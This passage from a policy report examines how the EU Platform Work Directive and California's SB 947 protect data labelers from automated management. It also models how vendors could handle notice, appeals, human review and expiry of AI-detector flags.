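The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, addresses many of these problems. It covers companies that organize people's paid work at a client's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. Vendors such as Outlier seem to fit this definition when their labelers work in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer's in-house team may not, because no outside client requests the work.

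The directive also makes it easier for people to prove that they are employees. But its rules on automated management protect freelancers too, as follows:

| When | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Before selection starts | Tell applicants about the automated systems it will use to select people |
| By the first working day | Explain what it monitors, which factors matter most in automated decisions, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment |
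| After an automated system makes or supports a significant decision | Explain the decision and provide a contact person with the authority to discuss it |
| When restricting, suspending or closing an account | Have a human make the decision, and give written reasons if an automated system made or supported it |
| When the person asks for their data | Provide it, including ratings and reviews, free of charge, and send it directly to another company on request |

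Platforms must also review the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. The reviewers need the authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for using it. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describes rights to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions, but gives no figures on how often people should expect to win.

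A platform may not use automated systems to infer someone's political opinions, health or union membership, or collect data about people while they aren't working or offering to work. It also may not identify someone by comparing their face with a database of stored faces. This seems to allow checking a selfie against the person's own identity document, but not searching all stored faces for a banned person who has opened a second account.

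A vendor that keeps track records can leave a labeler's account open but stop offering them work. The labeler could ask for an explanation, because access to assignments counts as a significant matter under the directive. But a human has to make the decision only if it is as harmful as a suspension, and it is uncertain when withholding work meets that test. A labeler who receives no tasks for months has a good case that it does, while someone who misses one project probably doesn't.

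Only four EU countries met the December 2, 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published draft laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

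A person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect, so a labeler in Vienna or Berlin must still rely mainly on the GDPR and existing labor law. Breaking those laws can lead to large fines. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for firing drivers through automated systems.

### California's law

California's Senate Bill 947 covers less. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the result. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system, confirm that a human reviewed the decision, and name someone to contact. The employee can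 ask for a description of their data that the system used. Retaliation is illegal, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

The law protects "employees" and doesn't expressly cover independent contractors. A June 2026 draft did cover them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators. The draft also covered deactivation and would have entitled workers to a copy of up to 12 months of their data. The final law defines employment broadly, as engaging, suffering or permitting someone to work, so a labeler whose contract says "contractor" might still qualify as an employee, but may have to win that argument before getting any of the law's protections.

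Even for employees, the rules apply to discipline and termination, not to choosing people for the next project. A vendor that stopped inviting low scorers could argue that it hadn't disciplined or terminated anyone.

The human check may also be weak, because the reviewer can corroborate a result using the same data that produced it. If an AI detector flags an honest labeler for using a stock phrase, the reviewer could see the phrase in the labeler's answers and approve the dismissal. The law lists better evidence, such as the person's other work and peer reviews, but doesn't require the reviewer to use it.

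### Notice, reasons, appeals and expiry

The cheapest remedy is for a vendor to tell labelers what it measures, how many items it will use and where the cut-off is, which it can do without revealing any gold items. It should also explain how uncertain an early score is. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, when workers faced a strict cut-off and could see their rating, most quit after falling below it. A labeler who has 8 of 10 items right may give up too soon unless they know that the vendor won't decide until item 50.

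Reasons help only if they are specific enough for a labeler to answer. "You got 9 of 20 medical items wrong" is more useful than "quality concerns", especially with three of those items attached. The vendor would have to retire the three items, which would cost at most $30 if each cost $10 to write. If several labelers complained about the same item, the vendor could discover that its accepted answer is wrong. Suspected AI use is harder to explain, because cheaters could learn from an exact explanation what to avoid. The vendor can still show the labeler the suspicious answers and let them explain how they wrote them.

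Appeals come too late for people who need the money now. At the survey's median of $435 a week, a four-week wait costs a labeler $1,740. Many people may not appeal. If half of the 48 honest people flagged in the example appealed and reviewers cleared 90% of those, about 26 would remain excluded.

Reviewing every flag before suspending anyone works much better. If reviewers are right 90% of the time about both honest people and cheats, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, only about five honest people would be excluded, along with 40 of the 50 cheats. If each review takes half an hour and costs $20, checking all 93 people would cost about $1,850, or less than $2 for each labeler in the pool. Reviewers should look at the work before they see the detector's result, since otherwise they may repeat its mistakes. If leaving someone on a project during the review is too risky, the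 vendor can offer them other work or pay them for the lost time if it clears them.

Letting flags expire limits the harm from mistakes that remain after review. Suppose an honest labeler could work on 12 projects and has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged on each. The labeler can expect to complete 11.4 projects if a flag affects only the current one, 10.5 if it also blocks the next two, and 8.7 if it never expires.

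A 12-month limit on keeping records applies to good scores too, so someone who takes a year off because of illness or to care for a child returns as a newcomer. The vendor could give departing labelers a signed copy of their scores before deleting its own copy. If they return, it could use those scores alongside a short, paid test.
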